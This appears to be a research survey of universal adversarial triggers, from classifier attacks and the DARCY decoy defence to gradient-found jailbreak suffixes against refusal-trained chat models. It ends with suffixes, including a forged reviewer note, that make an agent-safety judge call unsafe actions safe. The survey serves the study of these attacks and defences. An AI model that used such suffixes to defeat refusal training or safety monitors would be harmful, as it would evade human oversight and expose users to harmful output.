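*Translate your gibberish* (2023) describes a related weakness, in which nonsense inputs led Google, DeepL and Yandex to produce wrong or offensive translations between Russian and English. The attack used no gradients, so it didn't need copies of the services.

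## Triggers that read like English, and attempts to detect them

Anyone who saw "Siehe" seven times in a row, or "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a film review, would suspect something was wrong, and a program could notice it too. Song and colleagues found that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in the film-review dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words in normal reviews. Wallace and colleagues suggested looking for grammatical triggers in future research, because they would be harder to notice and easier to interpret.

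### Measuring how surprising a text is

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. *ConfGuard* (2025) gives the usual definition for a text of $m$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_m) = P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_m)^{-1/m}$$

$P$ is the probability of the whole text, the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the four words of "a very good film" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0025, so the perplexity is about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely words.

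Adding a three-word trigger in which each word has a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity to about 122, if the other probabilities stay the same. A filter with a limit of, say, 100 would reject the text. A filter can also delete one word at a time and look for large changes in perplexity. Deleting one of the trigger words would lower it to about 58. *ConfGuard* describes a check of this kind for triggers planted in training data.

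Triggers are harder to detect in longer texts. The same three words would raise the perplexity of a 40-word review from 50 to only about 72, well within the range of normal writing.

A single common word is even harder to detect. Atanasova and colleagues measured the perplexity of the claims in their fact-checking experiment and found that one-word triggers raised the average only from 11.92 to 12.96. The standard deviation for unaltered claims was about 46, so a perplexity limit strict enough to catch the triggers would also reject many unaltered claims. In attacks on refuted claims, the triggers slightly lowered the average.

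### Searching among phrases

Song and colleagues searched only phrases that a text generator could produce. The generator was trained on a large collection of English sentences to turn a vector of random numbers into a phrase. The attacker changes this vector instead of choosing the words directly.

The search starts with a random vector $n_0$. It puts the resulting phrase in front of a batch of reviews and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss for the correct label with respect to the vector. It then updates the vector:

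$$n_{t+1} = \Pi\big[\,n_t + \eta\,\nabla_{n_t} L(F(x'), y)\,\big]$$

Here $x'$ is a review with the phrase in front, $F$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the vector within a distance of 10 from $n_0$, because the generator produces poor English when a vector is too different from those it trained on.

The researchers ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting vectors. They scored each resulting phrase by adding the classifier's accuracy to 0.05 times the phrase's average loss per token under GPT-2, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. They chose the phrase with the lowest total, because a low total means that the phrase is both damaging and fluent.

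The table shows the percentage accuracy of a two-layer LSTM on film reviews. Without a trigger, the LSTM labelled 89.00% of positive and 82.57% of negative reviews correctly. The last column shows its accuracy with the most damaging of 256 phrases that the generator produced without gradient search.

| Reviews | Words added | Unconstrained search | Phrase search | Best random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
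| Positive | 3 | 18.92 | 43.01 | 54.46 |
| Positive | 5 | 10.67 | 25.85 | 50.28 |
| Positive | 8 | 15.51 | 26.95 | 43.23 |
| Negative | 3 | 9.10 | 19.96 | 66.78 |
| Negative | 5 | 5.26 | 17.11 | 43.75 |
| Negative | 8 | 2.85 | 8.55 | 39.69 |

Searching for natural phrases made the attack between 6 and 24 percentage points less effective. On negative reviews, the attacker needed eight words of near-English to do as much damage as three unconstrained words.

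Song and colleagues also tested words chosen without a gradient search. The best of 256 random three-word strings reduced accuracy to 49.17% on positive reviews and 32.79% on negative ones. An attacker can therefore lower accuracy considerably by trial and error, but the gradient search is much more effective.

Choosing the more fluent phrases at the end barely weakened the attack. Without GPT-2's score, the best eight-word phrases reduced accuracy to 26.84% and 7.68%, only slightly lower than in the table, but the perplexity of the phrase for positive reviews rose from roughly 940 to 6,600. Among the 256 candidates for negative reviews, fluency and strength were almost unrelated. Most of the lost strength therefore seems to come from limiting the search to what this generator can write, and a better generator might reduce the loss.

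On SNLI, adding "he was jailed" before the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.06%. The best random phrase of the same length reduced it to 0.09%, so searching for a trigger added almost nothing. Natural phrases may also be more likely to change the correct label, because "there is no", the three-word trigger for neutral pairs, can be read as part of the hypothesis and negate it.

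### Whether the phrases pass for English

Some of the phrases, such as "combined energy efficiency", are normal English, but others, such as "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", are not.

Song and colleagues ran the triggers through two online grammar checkers. For the film-review triggers, one checker found errors in 12.50% of words for the phrase search and 15.63% for the unconstrained search. The other found errors in 21.88% and 28.13%. These percentages match the six triggers published for each method, which total 32 words per method. If those were the triggers tested, the phrase search had four errors against five on one checker and seven against nine on the other, a difference too small to show that its triggers are more grammatical. The checkers also found few errors even in strings such as "drown soggy timeout", which suggests that a grammar checker would make a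 poor filter.

The human study is more convincing. Crowdworkers compared 450 pairs of triggers, with five people judging each pair. They chose the phrase-search trigger as more natural 77.78% of the time and the unconstrained one 10.93% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. With a review attached, the figures were 61.16% and 21.69%. Other workers judged single texts:

| Text | Judged natural | Judged unnatural |
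|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.11% | 14.40% |
| With a phrase-search trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% |
| With an unconstrained trigger | 22.84% | 72.00% |

Used as a filter, these workers would have caught about half of the texts with natural triggers and wrongly rejected one in seven normal texts. The natural triggers are harder to spot than the older ones but still quite noticeable. The workers earned one cent per judgement, which may have encouraged hasty answers, and nobody asked them whether the phrases changed a review's sentiment.

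People may be less bothered by odd words in longer texts. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) added unconstrained three-word triggers, such as "degrassi choreo oitnb", to the end of news articles and asked 78 people to rate the articles' readability. The average rating fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 out of 10 for 500-word articles and rose slightly for 50-word articles. But someone who finds an article readable can still notice three strange words at the end.

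### Transfer of the natural phrases

Phrases found on Song and colleagues' LSTM also worked on a classifier based on BERT, lowering its accuracy by 13.91 percentage points on positive reviews and 51.19 on negative ones. Phrases found on the BERT classifier lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41.26 and 25.33 points, respectively. Phrases also transferred between LSTMs trained on two collections of film reviews, lowering accuracy by 18 to 34 points. Song and colleagues give no transfer results for unconstrained triggers, so it is unclear whether natural phrases transfer better or worse than those do.

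A trigger's strength also depends on the classifier. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested unconstrained triggers on film reviews with three small network designs. With word vectors from BERT, the success rate was 43% on an LSTM, 25% on a convolutional network and 16% on a network that used self-attention, the mechanism BERT is built on. With GloVe vectors, the rates were 43%, 100% and 100% respectively. They conclude that self-attention offers some protection, but it did not with GloVe.

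### Fluent triggers that state an opinion

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) took a simpler approach to making triggers readable. It kept the word-by-word search of Wallace and colleagues but allowed only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. It also subtracted 0.00005 times the trigger's GPT-2 perplexity from the score that the search tries to maximise. A perplexity of 10,000 therefore lowers a candidate's score as much as a drop of 0.5 in the classifier's loss would.

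Natural-sounding three-word triggers reduced accuracy from 91% to 4% on positive film reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. The researchers' own unconstrained triggers reduced it to about 9% in both cases, so on these figures, natural wording makes the attack little or no less effective.

But the trigger they highlight for positive reviews is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and one of those for negative reviews is "wondrously radiant vitality". Both are grammatical, and someone might well write the first in a real review, but it plainly means that the film is bad. If a reviewer writes it and then praises the film, the correct label is unclear. The 2026 search evidently allowed the opinion words that Wallace and colleagues had banned, since its unconstrained trigger was "sucks lifeless lifeless". Just adding "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 38%.

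Arockiaraj and colleagues got strong, readable triggers largely by allowing words that may change a review's correct label. Song and colleagues banned a list of opinion words, and their triggers were weaker. The ban still missed some loaded words, such as "flat" and "empty" in one trigger for positive reviews. Neither study asked people to label the altered reviews.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried adversarial training. In each of 100 rounds, they searched for new triggers, added them to training reviews and retrained the classifier. According to the abstract, this raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. The detailed results start from 3%, for negative reviews attacked with the unconstrained search. The 12% seems to come from the experiment with readable triggers, so the abstract compares two different attacks.

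The improvement from 3% to 49% is substantial, and accuracy on normal reviews rose slightly, from 82% to 84%. But the attack still changed the label of about half the negative reviews. The researchers don't report testing the retrained classifier on readable triggers.

### Decoys for the search to find

Le and colleagues designed a defence called DARCY to control which triggers an attacker finds. The defender plants weaknesses in the classifier and watches for anyone who uses them.

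In one example, the defender chooses "queen gambit" as a decoy for the label "positive". They add the phrase to some negative reviews, label these positive, and include them in the training data. The classifier learns that "queen gambit" means "positive". An attacker who searches for a trigger that makes negative reviews look positive is then likely to find "queen gambit" or something similar, because the phrase lowers the loss so much.

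A second network, the detector, learns to recognise texts that contain decoys. It examines the output of the classifier's last layer instead of looking for the exact phrase, because the attacker's search may stop at a similar word. The defender can plant several decoys for each label and picks words that strongly affect the classifier.

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets with three kinds of classifier. With five decoys per label, it detected 95.4% to 100% of texts with triggers when the attacker used the ordinary search. The table shows the results for film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, including those for a version of the search that skips the 20 best candidates at each step.

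| Classifier | Detected, ordinary search | False alarms | Detected, search skips the best 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 100.0% | 0.8% | 89.4% | 3.2% |
| Convolutional | 99.3% | 2.4% | 71.5% | 5.4% |
| BERT | 100.0% | 1.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal texts that the detector wrongly flags. For the ordinary search, it ranged from 0.1% to 11.0% across all the tests and averaged about 3.1%. The paper's text gives an average of less than 1%, which does not match its detailed results. Even a low rate matters when attacks are rare. If one text in 1,000 contained a trigger, a rate of 3.1% would produce about 31 false alarms for every real attack.

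### Attackers who know about the defence

In those tests, the attacker did not know that the decoys existed. Le and colleagues also tested attackers who did know. These attackers trained their own detector to imitate DARCY's, then looked for triggers that the imitation missed. With one decoy per label, DARCY's detection rate fell almost to zero. With more than five it was about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it was above 98%. When these attackers also skipped the best candidates, the defender needed more decoys, up to 30 per label.

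Detection fell sharply when an attacker had access to the real detector and included it in the search for triggers, however many decoys the defender had planted. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) later reported triggers that escape this defence. If the detector fails, the consequences are especially serious because the decoys are real weaknesses that the defender has added to the classifier.

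Le and colleagues compared DARCY with five other detectors, but reported results for the other five only against attackers who were unaware of the detectors. One of the five was trained on triggers that the defender had found by attacking their own classifier. It did well on most datasets but caught only 37.1% of altered texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank when the classifier was a recurrent network.

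Perplexity filters look effective against the 2019 triggers partly because Wallace and colleagues did not try to evade them when searching for triggers. Song and colleagues and Arockiaraj and colleagues both used GPT-2 to favour fluent triggers, but neither group tested an actual filter, with a fixed threshold and a measured false-alarm rate.

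## Comparison with jailbreak suffixes for chat models

The trigger search finds tokens that make a chosen output more likely, whether that output is right or wrong. In 2020 a group that included Wallace used the search to get correct answers from language models. In 2023 another group used a method derived from it to make chat models comply with requests that their developers had trained them to refuse.

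### AutoPrompt: the same search, aimed at right answers

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure the knowledge in BERT and its relative RoBERTa before either is trained for a particular task. Both models first learn by filling in blanks in ordinary text, so the researchers turned each task into filling in a blank. To classify the review "a real joy.", they added the trigger "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank, then checked which words the model gave a high probability there. "Marvelous" counts towards the label "positive" and "worse" towards "negative".

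The probability of a label $y$ is the sum over its set of words $\mathcal{V}_y$:

$$p(y\mid x') = \sum_{w\in\mathcal{V}_y} p(\text{blank}=w\mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the input with the trigger and the blank. The search looks for the trigger that makes the correct labels as likely as possible over batches of examples. It scores each vocabulary token $w$ by

$$e_w\cdot\nabla\log p(y\mid x')$$

where $e_w$ is the token's embedding and the gradient is for the trigger position under consideration. This is HotFlip's estimate without the term for the current token, which is the same for every candidate and so cannot affect their order. The search then tests a shortlist on the model, as in 2019, and again uses one trigger for every input in the task.

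The table shows percentage accuracy on the two-class film reviews.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Further training on the task | 93.5 | 96.7 |

Some of AutoPrompt's improvement over the hand-written prompt may come from its label words rather than its trigger. The hand-written prompt used one word for each label ("terrible" and "fantastic"), while AutoPrompt could use up to five. Going from one word per label to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which is more than AutoPrompt's whole advantage over the hand-written prompt. Trigger length made little difference.

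Shin and colleagues also tested natural language inference on the SICK-E dataset. With three equally common labels, RoBERTa reached 69.3% accuracy and BERT 55.4%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and a BERT model trained on the task scored 84.0%. In their published example, the words selected for "contradiction" were "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor". "Nobody" is also the word that made SNLI models predict contradiction in 2019. A separate classifier picked these words from labelled SICK-E examples, so the choice may again partly reflect how people wrote the dataset.

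To retrieve facts from BERT, the researchers searched for one trigger per relation, such as the kind of music someone plays. With these triggers, BERT's first choice was right for 43.3% of facts, compared with 31.1% for hand-written prompts and 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. The results varied a lot between relations. Accuracy rose from 0.75% to 55.42% for kinds of music but fell from 73.93% to 40.17% for "is the capital of".

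Shin and colleagues conclude that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests suggested. They barred the search from using proper nouns and the answers in its training data, so that a trigger could not contain common answers. But they concede that some prompts mainly make the most frequent answer more likely. The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, enough to identify common answers, so part of the gain over earlier tests may come from those examples rather than from knowledge already in BERT.

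Another experiment shows that such scores can mislead. Given a sentence that states a fact, BERT identified the right answer 90.73% of the time, compared with 57.95% for a 2017 model built for the task. When the researchers replaced the answers in the sentences with random alternatives, such as "Yorkshire" for "Yokohama", BERT's accuracy fell to 56.43%, while the older model's stayed at 58.81%. BERT had often recalled the facts instead of reading them from the sentences.

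The method needs labelled examples, and it did little better than chance on two other tasks, one of which was recognising paraphrases. But it shows that a nearly nonsensical string can bring out behaviour that an ordinary prompt doesn't. Developers who train a model to withhold something worry about the same possibility.

### An attack on models trained to refuse

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, attacked chat models trained to decline harmful requests. Their method belongs to the same family as HotFlip, AutoPrompt and the method in the 2019 trigger paper, all of which they cite. It uses gradients to find a *jailbreak suffix*, a sequence of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply when a user adds it to a request.

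Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix across many kinds of harmful request and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. They report that it also drew objectionable content from the mid-2023 public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and from open models including LLaMA-2-Chat.

| | Triggers, 2017–2020 | Jailbreak suffixes, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | A classifier, question-answering model, translation service or text generator without refusal training | A chat assistant that its developers trained for safety |
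| Goal | A wrong label, a planted answer or a broad kind of text | Compliance with a specific harmful request |
| What stands in the way | Usually nothing designed to resist the attack | Refusal training, often with filters on inputs or outputs |
| Who places the string | Typically someone who supplies text to another person's system | Typically the user who makes the request |
| What counts as success | The model errs although the correct output has not changed, or writes the intended kind of text | The model gives a harmful response instead of refusing |
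| What "universal" ranges over | Inputs from one dataset, or questions of one type | Harmful requests, often on many subjects |

How inconspicuous the string has to be depends on who places it. Someone who plants a trigger in a review or a web page may need to get it past human readers. A user trying to jailbreak a chat model can type gibberish and only has to get it past the provider's checks, such as the perplexity filters described earlier.

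Measuring an attack's success also poses a different problem. In 2019 the main doubt was whether adding a trigger word such as "nobody" had changed the correct label. A harmful request normally stays harmful when a nonsense suffix is added, but researchers now have to judge free text, and a model can stop refusing without giving a useful answer. Early tests looked for particular strings in the response, a method that Meade, Patel and Reddy later called brittle. Their test used a second model to recognise harmful responses, but did not check whether those responses were relevant or helpful.

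The GPT-2 trigger is the early attack most similar to a jailbreak suffix, since both target generated text. The trigger had to introduce the subject and make the output hostile, whereas a jailbreak suffix only has to stop the model from refusing, because the user's request already contains the subject. This could make the jailbreak easier, except that the chat model has been trained to refuse.

### What the earlier experiments had left open

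Most elements of the 2023 attack had appeared by 2020: nonsense strings that work on many inputs, searches on two models at once, and transfer to models not used in the search, including commercial translation services.

None of the models in these experiments had refusal training, so the results could not show whether a few tokens could override it, and in 2020 there was no good way to tell.

The experiments with adversarial training gave only a hint of how well refusal training would resist jailbreak suffixes. Adversarial training made HotFlip less successful on AG News but didn't stop it, even though those classifiers had trained on the attack itself. Refusal training usually teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests, which doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse when a request is followed by optimised gibberish.

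### Suffixes that do not carry over

Zou and colleagues' results led many people to believe that a suffix found on one chat model would work on most others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. "Universal" in their title means working across models, whereas in the 2019 work it meant working across inputs. The paper's later title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, avoids the ambiguity.

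They measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful responses, and counted any decrease as zero. Six of the 13 models had undergone *preference optimisation* for safety, in which developers train a model on judgements about which of its answers are better. Suffixes found using the same combinations of models as Zou and colleagues barely affected these six. For three of the six, including Llama2-7B-Chat, the average increase over three suffixes was zero, so none of the suffixes raised the share of harmful responses.

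Suffixes found on Llama2-7B-Chat did not transfer to the 13-billion-parameter version, or the other way round. Suffixes also often failed on the model they were optimised on. The three optimised on the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful responses by an average of 4 percentage points. Two of them produced no harmful responses, so the third must have raised the rate by about 12 points, or 3 requests out of 25.

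Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues trained one on responses from Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, it gave harmful responses to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with zero for the original model. But the search found effective suffixes for it within the first few steps. The model had learned Llama 2's refusals without its resistance to the attack. Similarly, an imitation translator can match a service's quality without closely reproducing its behaviour.

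On four models trained by imitation, suffixes worked slightly better on new requests than on the 25 used to find them. They also worked on other subjects, such as hate speech. So these suffixes were universal in the 2019 sense, although they did not reliably transfer between models.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo that Zou and colleagues had reported, but they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not claim that the earlier results were wrong, and they caution that companies may have patched their services in the meantime. The failed searches also do not prove that no transferable suffix exists. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and many of those on the more resistant models had found nothing by then.

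### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of four open chat models to find out why some suffixes transfer. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each model, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

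Earlier research had found that refusal is linked to a particular direction in a model's internal representations. To estimate this direction, $v$, researchers average the model's internal vectors for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. Ball and colleagues defined the *push* of a suffix as the amount by which it moves a request away from refusal:

$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}}\cdot v \;-\; a_{\text{request + suffix}}\cdot v$$

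where $a$ is the model's internal vector after reading the text. If the dot product is 8 for a request alone and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.

Push predicted success on all four models and was the strongest predictor on three. With the other factors at their average values, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Vicuna, the strongest predictor was how strongly the request itself pointed towards refusal. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and their effect differed between models.

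Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in transfer on every model. This fits the finding that suffixes can work across subjects, since a suffix that weakens refusal in general doesn't need to match the topic.

The explanation is somewhat circular, as was the geometric account of the GPT-2 trigger. Representations linked to refusal will naturally look different when a model does not refuse. Ball and colleagues therefore changed the search to favour suffixes that shifted these representations further. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.38% to 2.14%, which supports a causal role for the shift, but 2.14% was the best result of six variants and is still low.

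Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. The researchers analysed transfer between only one pair of models, and found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 for the analysis to identify any significant predictors. Together, the studies by Ball and colleagues and by Meade and colleagues suggest that a suffix often transfers to new requests, but that transfer to a new model depends heavily on the model. This would reconcile Meade and colleagues' findings with Ball and colleagues' description of transfer as well established.

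### Where the attacks stood in 2026

By October 2026, gradient search was only one of many ways to attack a language model. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reviews earlier attacks that need only a model's outputs. Some improve a prompt by repeated mutation and selection, and others try large numbers of random variations until one works. Published defences have done poorly against attackers who adapt to them. The paper cites work by Nasr and colleagues that bypassed 12 recent defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

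Many applications now use language models to make decisions, such as scoring answers, blocking dangerous requests or choosing which model should handle a query. According to the same review, researchers have also found universal strings that inflate scores, get past guard models and send any query to the more expensive model. The attacker in these cases wants a wrong decision, as in the classifier experiments of 2019.

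### A decision model with one weakness for many tasks

Liu and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that makes decisions but writes no text. A developer gives Jev a question with fixed answer options, such as whether a news item is about sport, and the application sends the text to be classified in a separate field. Jev returns a probability for each option in about 0.3 seconds. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which performs one task, it performs a new task whenever the question changes. Developers use it to sort content and to check whether the actions of AI agents are safe.

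The attacker in the study can add up to 32 tokens to the end of the text but cannot change the question. As in the film-review experiments, a ban on certain words is meant to keep the correct answer unchanged. The suffix for the sports question, for instance, may not contain "sport", "team" or "league". The attacker always tries to turn a correct "yes" into "no".

Since the attacker sees only Jev's probabilities, the search uses no gradients. It starts with a short text, makes random changes with words from a list of about 110, and keeps the versions that raise the probability of "no". For a universal suffix, it averages that probability over ten documents, much as Wallace and colleagues averaged the loss over a batch. A search may test 5,000 candidates, which takes about 50,000 queries and would cost roughly $2.50 at the price the researchers give for emails.

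The researchers told Jev to ignore its instructions, asked it to answer "no", and added a forged copy of its output to emails, but none of this changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. By contrast, a search across nine public datasets found suffixes that changed the answer for 58 of 180 individual documents (32%). It also found one universal suffix per dataset, and these changed the answer for 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

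The nine tasks differed widely. For six of them, the table gives the percentage of documents whose answer changed. The last column is for a single suffix that the researchers had found using full research papers and the question of whether a paper was about computer science.

| Documents | Separate search for each document | Universal suffix found on this dataset | Suffix found on research papers |
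|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 30 | 10 | 90–100 |
| Abstracts of research papers | 40 | 10 | 90–100 |
| 20 Newsgroups forum posts | 55 | 42 | 90–100 |
| DBpedia encyclopedia entries | 5 | 63 | 90–100 |
| Patents | 30 | 67 | 90–100 |
| Court decisions | 15 | 57 | 45 |

The 90–100% figure highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from one unusually strong suffix on five datasets, with 20 documents from each. The average over all 72 combinations of a suffix and a different dataset was 18%. Without the six results in the last column, the average falls to roughly 12%, so most suffixes transferred poorly.

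The last column also shows that the 43% figure understates Jev's weakness. On AG News, the search found a suffix that changed 10% of answers, but a far stronger one existed. The search may have missed it partly because, as described, it stops at the first suffix that passes its test and then shortens that suffix. The AG News result therefore does not show that Jev is more robust than the 2019 LSTMs, which five words could break on the same dataset.

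Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to one model handling all the tasks. It probably also matters that the attacker's goal is always to turn "yes" into "no". Eight of the nine universal suffixes contain "no" or "false", and five are questions about whether the negative answer is accurate. A suffix that pushes Jev towards "no" on any question does not have to include anything specific to sport or patents. The study did not look for suffixes that turn "no" into "yes". These might be harder to find, just as the 2019 triggers had much less effect on contradictions than on entailments.

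The suffixes aren't simply instructions that Jev follows. For the five phrased as questions, telling Jev to treat the text as untrusted did not weaken the effect. The exact wording mattered, since none of the altered versions tested changed more than 4% of answers overall.

The researchers also tested records of AI agents' actions that Jev had correctly judged unsafe. On one benchmark, a universal suffix changed the verdict to "safe" for 9 of 30 new records, but on another, a suffix did so for only 1 of 30. The more successful suffix was a note falsely claiming that a reviewer had checked the actions and found them safe. Unlike a meaningless trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes", this note might also carry some weight with a human judge. Such a suffix would still be a serious problem for a developer who relies on Jev to stop a dangerous agent, because the agent's records can include text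 written by outsiders.
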